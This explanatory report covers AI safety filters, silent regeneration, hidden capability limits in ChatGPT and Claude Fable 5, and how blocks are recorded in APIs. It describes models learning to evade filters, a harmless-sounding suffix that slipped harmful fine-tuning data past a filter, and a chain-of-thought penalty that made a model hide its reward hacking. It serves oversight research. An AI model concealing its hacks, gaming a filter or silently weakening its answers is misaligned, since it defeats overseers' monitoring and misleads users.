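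| Model | Harm: original | Harm: boundary reward | Harm: u alone | Helpfulness: original | Helpfulness: boundary reward | Helpfulness: u alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.79 |

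All four models were less harmful than the originals and about as helpful. The scores also moved toward the extremes, as intended. On jailbreaks, the share of the 7B model's drafts that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%.

In the three Qwen models, training on quality alone (u) reduced harm about as much as training with the boundary term, but in Gemma the boundary term made a clear improvement. Each result comes from a single training run, with answers of at most 96 tokens.

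Rewarding the filter term without u worked for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse nearly everything. Filter quality also mattered. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7B model on the verdicts of a smaller filter, ShieldGemma-2B, harm fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10.

One variant rewarded the model for making its answers to unsafe-looking prompts more blatantly unsafe, which was meant to help the filter catch them. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's answers instead of 33, but the harm score still nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27, because the model also refused less often and the filter didn't catch everything. A developer who pairs a filter with silent regeneration should be wary of any reward for blatant harm, since each blocked draft leads to another attempt.

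Boundary guidance also doesn't correct the filter's blind spots. If the filter gives the teaspoon instructions a score of 0.02, training rewards them as it would an exemplary answer. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could increase harms that the filter confidently misjudges. GPT-4.1's ratings suggest that this wasn't common in their tests, though GPT-4.1 would have missed such cases if it shared the filter's blind spot.

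### Harmful examples that pass the filter

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customers' own examples. The company can first run a filter over these examples and drop any that the filter blocks. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) tests how much harm the remaining examples do.

The experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and PureBad, a dataset of only harmful examples. The filter Granite Guardian missed 3% of PureBad. Removing the examples it caught restored much of the safety lost in unfiltered fine-tuning, and the model kept its general abilities. The model's safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 79%, compared with 56% when the filter was Llama Guard 3, which missed 18% of PureBad.

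Examples that were only partly unsafe did more damage. The researchers added a harmless-sounding ending, worded to get past Granite Guardian, to every harmful response. The filter's miss rate rose from 3% to 34%, and the model's safety score dropped to 15%. The filter could only keep or drop whole examples, so when the ending got an example through, the model trained on the harmful part too. A chatbot's saved drafts could cause the same problem if, for example, a set of overdose instructions ended with advice to seek help.

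*Shape it Up!* proposes running the filter on the response so far, every few words, to get a safety score V that changes as the text goes on. The training then minimises, for each stretch of text,

V × (imitation loss) + (1 − V) × λ × (divergence from the original model)

Imitation loss measures how far the model is from reproducing the example, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Where the text looks safe, V is near 1 and the model learns from it as usual. Where it looks unsafe, V is near 0 and training holds the model to its original behaviour, even if a reassuring ending follows.

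This method did about 20% better than the best earlier defence in the paper's comparison. The paper also proves a limit on how much harm the model can learn, but the limit depends on the filter's error. If the filter scores the teaspoon instructions as safe throughout, V stays near 1 and the model learns them in full.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake in which Google applied a penalty for reward hacking to this written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

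Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, wording about hacks became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

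If those features track the number of hacks, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Anyone relying on the 61% drop in wording would have thought hacking was becoming much rarer when it was becoming more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

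Unlike Google's penalty, an output filter checks the text that can do the damage. If training removes the recognisable overdose instructions from a model's answers, fewer people receive instructions, even if the teaspoon version survives. Google's penalty acted on the reasoning, so the model could avoid it by describing its work differently, without changing the solutions, where the damage was. The training also degraded the evidence that would have revealed the hacks.

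Ordinary training may make this kind of concealment easier. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that both reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Models already differ considerably in this ability. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

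Developers can train for readable reasoning without using a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning according to its mutual information with the output, meaning how much someone who reads the reasoning learns about what the model will produce. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and it improved all three. Since the reward doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, developers can still use monitors to check the result.

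### Using the detector only at the end

In 2025, AI safety researchers debated on their forums whether developers should use a detector of unsafe models during training. One side proposed that developers train a model without the detector, test the finished model once, and throw it away if it fails.

Suppose 1 training run in 10 produces a safe model, and the test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 runs, 9 safe models and 9 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being safe. If the developer instead penalises failure throughout training, the outcome may be much worse, because a slight change that fools the test can be easier to learn than a thorough one that makes the model safe. In the extreme case, every model passes but only 1 in 10 is safe.

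The end-of-training test is plain redrawing applied to whole models. The developer discards models that fail without training the next one to pass, so the test stays as accurate as it was. Redrawing models is very expensive, though, because the developer has to train between five and six on average in this example to get one that passes. The method also needs a good test and training runs that produce safe models often enough. If 1 run in 100 produces a safe model, and safe models are only twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being safe.

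Training runs also tend to fail together, because the same people use similar methods for all of them. Suppose a developer's methods are equally likely to be ones that produce a safe model 20% of the time or ones that never do. If the first run passes the test, the model has a 50% chance of being safe. If ten runs fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is only 19%. A long series of failures is evidence against the methods, just as repeated blocks are evidence that a prompt is dangerous, so at some point the developer should stop repeating the training and change the methods.

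*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* defends the other side. It argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour, and that current models are fairly well behaved in some important ways. Bayes' rule shows what the two sides disagree about:

odds that a passing model is safe = odds that a run produces a safe model × (pass rate of safe models / pass rate of unsafe models)

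Saving the test for the end protects the last factor, which is 9 in the example. Training on the test may reduce that factor to 1, but it may also make safe models more common. If it raises their share from 10% to 60%, the developer is better off, because a passing model is then safe 60% of the time instead of 50%. If it raises their share only to 30%, the developer is worse off. Training on the test early, before a model can fool it, would presumably be more likely to leave the developer better off.

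The test can't tell the developer which of these has happened, because nearly every model passes in both cases.

### Keeping one filter out of training

A developer who trains on a filter's verdicts therefore needs a second filter that isn't used in training. In the teaspoon example, the original filter's block rate falls to about 1%, just as it would if the model had stopped writing overdose instructions. But a second filter that recognised teaspoons would flag nearly a third of the new model's drafts.

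The second filter is only useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, so it should come from a different developer or use a different method. It also needs access to the drafts as the model writes them, including any the system would discard, and people should read a sample of the drafts on which the two filters disagree. Ratings from a third model can also be useful. Ball and Haupt had Gemini 2.5 Flash re-rate the four models they had trained on the filter term alone. Its ratings, like GPT-4.1's, showed that harm had fallen in all four, but they showed that helpfulness had also fallen in every model except the largest.

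Developers with several detectors could find out how much separation they need by training a small model against one detector, then measuring how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse the other detectors become at spotting the remaining misbehaviour. If the others also get worse, keeping one out of training offers little protection.

When the reserved filter finds a problem, it is better to look at what it flagged, change the training data or the method, and test the new model than to add the filter's verdicts to the training reward. Training on the verdicts would leave the developer without an independent measurement. Repeatedly adjusting the training until the result looks good also fits the model to the filter to some extent, so the developer should consult the most accurate filter least often.

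## ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5: answers changed without notice

In two public controversies, a company altered its chatbot's answers after a safety check fired and didn't tell the user. In September 2025, OpenAI sent some ChatGPT messages to a model other than the one the user had chosen. In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened some answers from Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had released to the public. Both cases involved substitution rather than redrawing the answer.

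The arithmetic of repeated drafts doesn't apply here, because no filter was given extra chances to miss something. But the user's position is much the same. Someone who receives a regenerated draft also sees an ordinary answer, doesn't know there is a false alarm to report and has no reason to try another tool. The main argument for secrecy, that a visible block helps attackers, also applies to regeneration. Regeneration may not provoke the same anger, because a regenerated answer comes from the model at full strength, while Anthropic set out to make answers worse.

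### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced the routing on 2 September, more than three weeks before users noticed it. The company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

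OpenAI had reason to worry about the models people were choosing. The Decoder reports that an update in spring 2025 made GPT-4o, a popular ChatGPT model, so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. OpenAI withdrew the update. But some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and complained that its successor, GPT-5, was cold.

On 27 September a user, Lex, published evidence that the routing had begun. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* describes telemetry, the technical data an app records in the background, which showed ChatGPT passing messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. According to The Decoder, harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch in Lex's tests, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. Other users got similar results. A second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini,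 seemed to handle messages that might be asking for something illegal.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety router. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. The router worked on one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

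That disclosure is limited because users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it. They also have to keep asking, because the next message may go to a different model. The router could in principle send even that question to a model other than the one that wrote the puzzling answer.

Many of the complaints came from paying subscribers. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they couldn't turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. One subscriber called the model menu "basically UI theater". According to The Decoder, other critics found the system patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

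None of OpenAI's safety reasons requires hiding the switch. Suppose the parent with the paracetamol question is instead writing in a panic because the child has already swallowed some tablets. A more careful model might well give a better answer, and OpenAI's case for routing is based on messages like this one. ChatGPT could still tell the parent about the switch in one line of text.

ChatGPT did start showing such a line, the label "Used GPT-5". A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quotes an OpenAI help article explaining that the label may appear when the system chose a different model for that message, for example because it detected signs of acute distress. The label lets users see a substitution that was previously silent.

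In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, another forum post, a user who kept seeing the label couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had switched models or mislabelled the answer. Someone in the first thread rejected OpenAI's explanation and insisted that the company was routing messages to save resources. The label identifies the model but doesn't explain why ChatGPT switched in that case, so users who distrust OpenAI can supply their own reason.

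According to OpenAI's release notes, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so users there can no longer pick GPT-4o and get GPT-5, which had caused most of the trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an earlier update to the default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. There is less reason to switch to another model when the default handles distress better.

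### Weakened answers in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic described new filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using Claude's output to train a rival model). When one of these filters blocked a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. This happened in under 5% of sessions.

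Anthropic described another filter on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a safety report. It screened for requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the software for a model's first long stage of training, spreading that training across many machines, or designing AI chips.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it writes,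 to push the output towards or away from some quality. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters, often extra ones that a company can switch on for selected requests.

Some press reports wrongly described this as a hidden change of model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* made the same mistake and also credited researchers with finding the behaviour, although Anthropic had disclosed it.

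Outsiders can detect a switch to another model more easily than a weakened answer from the same model. Lex could expose OpenAI's router because a switch leaves the other model's name in the technical data. A weakened Fable 5 answer still comes from Fable 5, so an outsider can judge only by its quality. If the safeguard lowered the model's success rate on some kind of task from 80% to 70%, a tester would need about 300 tasks with the safeguard and 300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. The results without the safeguard would be hard to get because the public couldn't turn it off.

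Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected could be much higher. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguards would affect about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of traffic, the safeguards would affect 3%.

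A researcher in one of those organisations has reason to suspect that any bad answer was weakened. Suppose 10% of ordinary answers and 30% of weakened answers are disappointing. If Anthropic weakens 30% of the researcher's answers, a disappointing answer has a 56% chance of being a weakened one. For a user picked at random from all traffic, the chance is about 1 in 1,100.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

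Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company didn't want foreign adversaries using Claude to improve their chips, which would erode an American advantage. These reasons explain why Anthropic would restrict the requests, but not why it hid the restriction when it was openly restricting help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

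When Anthropic apologized, it also explained why it had hidden the safeguards. According to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs, the company's account for developers, said on X that people can probe visible safeguards, so they must be robust, which takes time. It said Anthropic could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

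The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Anyone who can see when a filter blocks a request can use that to learn the filter's limits, so a company can make the filter block more than it needs to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these extra requests, which the company knows are probably harmless, a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only requests in this margin. If nobody can tell when the filter has been triggered, the margin can be smaller and include fewer harmless requests.

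A hidden false alarm does more damage than a visible one. Suppose a hidden filter catches 1 harmless request in 10,000, while a visible one needs a wider margin and catches 1 in 1,000. The hidden filter is better for harmless users only if an unannounced weak answer harms them less than ten times as much as an announced answer from Opus 4.8. That may be true for a quick question, but it is unlikely for someone who builds a month of experiments on the answer.

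A low rate of false alarms is also hard to verify when users can't report them. Anthropic could have staff review flagged requests, but it would lose the complaints it could use to identify harmless requests that its filter keeps catching. When it made the safeguard visible, it asked users to report mistaken flags, which it said would help it tune the filters.

Secrecy probably also works better against harmless researchers than against rival laboratories. Anthropic had announced in the system card that it would weaken these answers, so a rival laboratory knew to check for it. A well-funded laboratory can run hundreds of comparisons against other models, while a doctoral student usually can't. The one remaining advantage of secrecy is that a rival who doesn't notice the weakening wastes time on bad advice instead of moving to another model, but a harmless researcher caught by mistake wastes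 the same time.

### The critics' case

The reaction began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports objections from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Some objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself, so a notice could satisfy only the first group.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, belonged mostly to the first group. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible filters, though he found them frustrating. He objected to making a model less capable without telling the user, and asked why Anthropic hadn't built a filter that openly downgraded AI research requests too. He wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world for work in his own field.

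Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research. Suppose a researcher has Fable 5 write code for two training methods to compare them, and the filter fires on only one request. The method with the weaker code loses the comparison, and the researcher publishes a false result. If the block had been visible, the researcher would have known to write that code some other way.

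Visible fallbacks also interfere with measurement, but testers can see where. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the model passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If the fallback had been hidden, testers would have had only the 22.0% and could not have separated the model's ability from the effect of the safeguards.

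Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the policy would hold back people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Notifying users does not resolve either objection, but it does let those researchers choose another tool.

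Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised a problem for the whole field. He wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic gave its critics material for that argument by hiding a safeguard that also protected its commercial position. The distillation filter protected that position too, but Anthropic notified users when it fired.

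### The reversal, and what happened to false alarms

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Requests flagged as frontier model development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API developers would get a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

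Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the revision in a changelog dated 11 June. Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguard and kept an account of the first version only in section 7.6, on model welfare. In that section, Anthropic mentions "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which were apparently fixed in the version it launched. Readers who want the original description have to look for quotations such as Willison's.

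ClaudeDevs warned that the change would cause more false alarms for a while, because the visible safeguard would be easier to get around and Anthropic would have to make it broader until the filter improved. This prediction is hard to check. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. The figures Anthropic published later concern biology and cybersecurity.

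False alarms did rise in cybersecurity. The export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This supports Anthropic's claim about visible safeguards, since outsiders found a gap within days and the fix disrupted ordinary programmers' work.

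False alarms fell in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the filter should catch, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In August it reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks.

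Fewer fallbacks could also mean that the filter misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches them, but it gives no miss rate. Since the old filter blocked nearly everything in biology, most of the drop probably comes from harmless requests. The parent's question about a toxic dose of paracetamol for a toddler is still hard to classify, because everyday health questions now usually reach Fable 5 while toxicology questions still go to the fallback model, and this question is both.

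Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that its cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. This figure probably reflects the August improvement rather than a further reduction, because Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

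The biology filter blocked almost everything at first, but within about two months blocking had fallen by 85%, and its notices stayed visible throughout. This suggests that the extra false alarms from a visible safeguard can be temporary, at least where a company works hard on the filter. Secrecy let Anthropic release earlier and with fewer complaints.

### What the companies tell their own models

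Both companies' published rules for their models favour declining openly. In Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic trains Claude to hold, Anthropic tells Claude to be transparent when it declines. Claude doesn't always have to give a reason, but it shouldn't give a watered-down answer while pretending to do otherwise, which Anthropic considers a form of dishonesty. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with so that they can seek help elsewhere.

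The hidden safeguard produced the kind of answer this rule forbids. Anthropic could reply that the rule applies to Claude, and that the company's software weakened the answer. If a steering vector lowers the quality of an answer, the model may still be doing its best. Prompt modification is harder to defend, because if Anthropic used the added text to tell Claude to help less and not say so, it was instructing the model to break its own constitution.

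While developing the safeguards, Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about them and interviewed the models. The Fable 5 system card reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, raised several concerns, and that Anthropic had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version but still had some concerns. Interviews with a model are weak evidence of anything beyond its training, though a model trained on Anthropic's constitution could be expected to object.

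In the 2025 editions of its corresponding document, the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to mislead users and counted deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a kind of lying. Turley defended the router by saying that OpenAI's goal was to deliver answers aligned with the Model Spec. The answers may well have met that standard, but the switch to GPT-5 was surely material to someone who had chosen GPT-4o, and ChatGPT disclosed it only when asked.

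Both companies could close the gap by holding the whole system to the rules they set for the model. The system could still regenerate silently when the filter blocks a harmless draft by mistake and the next draft answers the question fully, because the user loses nothing and isn't misled. But if the only draft that passes leaves out the dose the parent asked about, the system would have to disclose the omission.

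## What a block leaves on record

A company can only tell users about a block if its software recorded it. Anthropic's API gives developers a fairly detailed record, and its documentation from late 2026 covers a blocked request from start to finish.

### One blocked request

When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 before the model writes anything, the response arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success. In Anthropic's example, the part of the response that would normally hold the answer is empty. The "stop_reason" field, which records why the model stopped writing, contains "refusal". Two more fields contain the category, "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation that the request could enable cyber harm. The usage record shows 412 input tokens and no output tokens.

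Anthropic has five categories, and charges for some of these early blocks but not others.

| Category | What the filter suspects | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware or attacks on software | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | An attempt to get the model's internal reasoning into its answer | Yes |
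| general_harms | Another area covered by the usage policy | No |

The category can be empty, because some refusals don't match any of the five. The response also omits the filter's score and the words that triggered the block. The programmer learns that the request looked like help with an attack, but not why. Anthropic has an obvious reason to omit these details, since they would help people probe the filter.

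*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide that Anthropic published on the day it released the model, lists only the categories "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic was then still weakening answers about frontier model development without telling anyone, so a developer who triggered that safeguard received no refusal. The "frontier_llm" category came with the visible safeguard that replaced it.

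These fields cover blocks by a filter. When the model itself declines, according to Anthropic, the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

### When another model answers

A developer who switches on fallback can let Anthropic pick the second model according to the category of the block, or name up to three models for the API to try in order. If Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, the response lists Opus 4.8 as the model and opens with a marker containing both models' names and the block's category. A list called "usage.iterations" has an entry for every attempt, including the one that failed.

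Anthropic recommends retrying on a different model. Bricken and colleagues explain that the blocked text stays in the conversation, so resubmitting it to the same model triggers the same filter. Anthropic also sets safeguards for each model according to its capabilities, so a request that is too risky for Fable 5 may be acceptable for a weaker model. Regenerating a response with the same model gives one filter several chances to miss harmful text, while a fallback model is usually less capable of doing damage.

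"Reasoning_extraction" has no recommended fallback. It usually results from prompting the model to write out its thinking before it answers, so Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt.

### Where the record thins out

Many companies detect software failures by counting errors. A refusal has the status code for success, so it isn't counted. Anthropic also labels a refused request "succeeded" in a batch, which is a large set of requests that a developer sends together. A developer who processes 10,000 documents overnight could see 10,000 successes and find some of the results empty. Willison (2026), in *llm-anthropic 0.28*, announced a new version of a tool for using Claude that raises an explicit error when the model refuses.

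Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert on the gap between them. If a filter blocks 1,000 requests and the fallback model answers 900 of them, the gap is the 100 requests that got no answer. But the two counts can match by accident because of a feature called sticky routing.

For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends later turns straight to the fallback model, which avoids paying for attempts that the filter would probably block. Those turns carry no marker, because no model refused them, but they still count as fallback answers. If the 900 conversations continue for another 100 turns in total, the developer counts 1,000 refusals and 1,000 fallback answers, and the alert does not fire even though 100 users got no answer. The developer can avoid this by counting only fallback answers whose usage record also lists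 a failed attempt.

Sticky routing can also leave users unsure which model is answering. Suppose the parent with the paracetamol question is using an app that displays a notice whenever it finds a marker. The filter blocks the third of ten questions, and Opus 4.8 answers it and the remaining seven. The parent sees one notice for those eight answers and could reasonably assume that Fable 5 had resumed after the first. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record on every turn because it lists the fallback model even when the marker is missing.

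If a filter stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, the stream's opening message has already listed Fable 5 as the author. Software that reads the model's name only there will credit Fable 5 with text that Opus 4.8 wrote. Anthropic has since fixed a related problem. At launch, according to Bricken and colleagues, a stream contained no sign of a block that occurred before any text was written. The current documentation describes a marker at the start of the stream in that case.

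All of these records go to the developer. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic (2026) explains that its own apps show the user which model handled the request, while the API returns this information to the developer's software. Anthropic encourages developers to set up fallbacks so that users don't run into refusals, but lets developers decide whether to tell users when the model has switched.

*Fallback credit*, another page of Anthropic's documentation, does warn against silent retries in one case. If the first model ran tools, such as a web search, before the block, a retry may run them again and charge for them twice. The page tells developers to report the cost or the error in that case "rather than retrying silently". The warning is meant to prevent surprise charges, and it concerns the program or person that made the request, who may not be the end user.

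### What a blocked request costs

On 2 June 2026, a week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic stopped charging for requests that it refuses before the model writes anything (Anthropic, *Claude Platform*, 2026). It resumed charging for "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" on 24 September (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

The charge is meant to make large-scale probing expensive. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, so 100,000 blocked requests of 412 tokens each cost $412 in a billed category and nothing in an unbilled one. That won't stop a well-funded attacker, but it adds up for someone who automates the search and sends millions of variations. Blocked requests also count towards the limit on how many requests an account can send.

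A single false alarm of that length costs less than half a cent. Long conversations cost more because the model receives the whole history with each request. At 100,000 tokens, a wrongly blocked request costs about a dollar before discounts, so it matters that Anthropic bills only where it measures few false alarms. Anthropic resumed billing for blocked biology requests about a month after it retrained the filter that had been blocking almost every biology question. Blocked cybersecurity requests are still free, which suggests that filter still catches too many ordinary programmers.

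Billing also gives developers a reason to read the record. The main token counts in a response cover only the model that answered, while "usage.iterations" lists everything the developer may have to pay for. A developer who checks only the main counts will find that they don't match the bill, and may discover the blocks that way.

### A benchmark score with a known cause

Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. In 20.9% of trials, Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task after a safety refusal. Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own.

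An evaluator can learn most, but not all, of what they would want to know about the 3.7-point gap from the record. If the diverted trials had been typical, the mixture of the two models should have scored about 86.9%. The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Opus 4.8 may be unusually weak at the diverted tasks, or taking over a task that another model has half finished may be hard. If the whole gap comes from the diverted trials, the success rate in those trials was about 18 points below what Mythos 5 would have achieved.

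Chance could also account for part of the gap. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each ran 445 trials, five per task. If Fable 5 did the same and every trial was independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 4.5 points, which is larger than the gap. The true margin is probably narrower because the models attempted the same tasks. An evaluator with the fallback records could compare only the trials in which no filter fired.

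If Anthropic had weakened the answers silently, outside evaluators would have concluded that Fable 5 was 1.6 points better than Opus 4.8 at this kind of work, when the underlying model was 5.3 points better. They couldn't have run Mythos 5 to check, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners.

Other results in the system card fit the same explanation. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software engineering, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. For ProgramBench, in which a model must reconstruct a program from its compiled form, Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 because the cybersecurity filter blocks the task.

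### What other companies return

OpenAI reports some blocks as errors, which ordinary monitoring will catch. Its *Cybersecurity checks* describes a system that watches a customer's traffic for suspicious activity and can suspend access to a model once the activity passes a threshold. Requests then fail with the code "cyber_policy". A harmless request sent during the suspension would presumably fail with the same code, so a developer can't assume that the failed prompt caused the error. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain, sometimes partway through a stream.

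Developers can give OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can suspend one person instead of the whole company. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a milder step, in which OpenAI holds back a user's answer while it runs extra checks. If the answer fails, no text appears.

When a safety check fails, the user sees a slow response if the system silently retries, or a message that the content isn't available if it refuses. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks people who are repeatedly blocked by mistake to send the exact safety message, the time, the model and the request's identification number, but after a silent retry the user has no message to send.

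OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained that requests to its GPT-5.3-Codex programming model might go to the older GPT-5.2 if they looked like cybersecurity work. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a message about the switch, and OpenAI promised to add it to its other programs within days.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and adds its own filter. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error, while a blocked answer produces a success code and the reason "content_filter". A developer who monitors only errors would therefore miss the blocked answers. If the developer requests several answers at once, each blocked one is labeled separately.

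Azure also records when a filter didn't run, which the other signals leave out. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through anyway, and the response includes an error message indicating that the contents are not filtered. This matters for a system that regenerates, because the filter may block the first draft and then time out on the second. Software that looks only for a block will treat the second draft as having passed, although nothing has checked it and the earlier block makes it riskier than most drafts.

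When Google's Gemini API blocks a prompt or an answer, it returns an error and doesn't return the blocked text. Google's *Safety settings* lists codes such as "jailbreak" and "blocklist" for prompts. The code "safety" can mean that the filter blocked either the prompt or the answer, so the developer may not know whether the model wrote anything.

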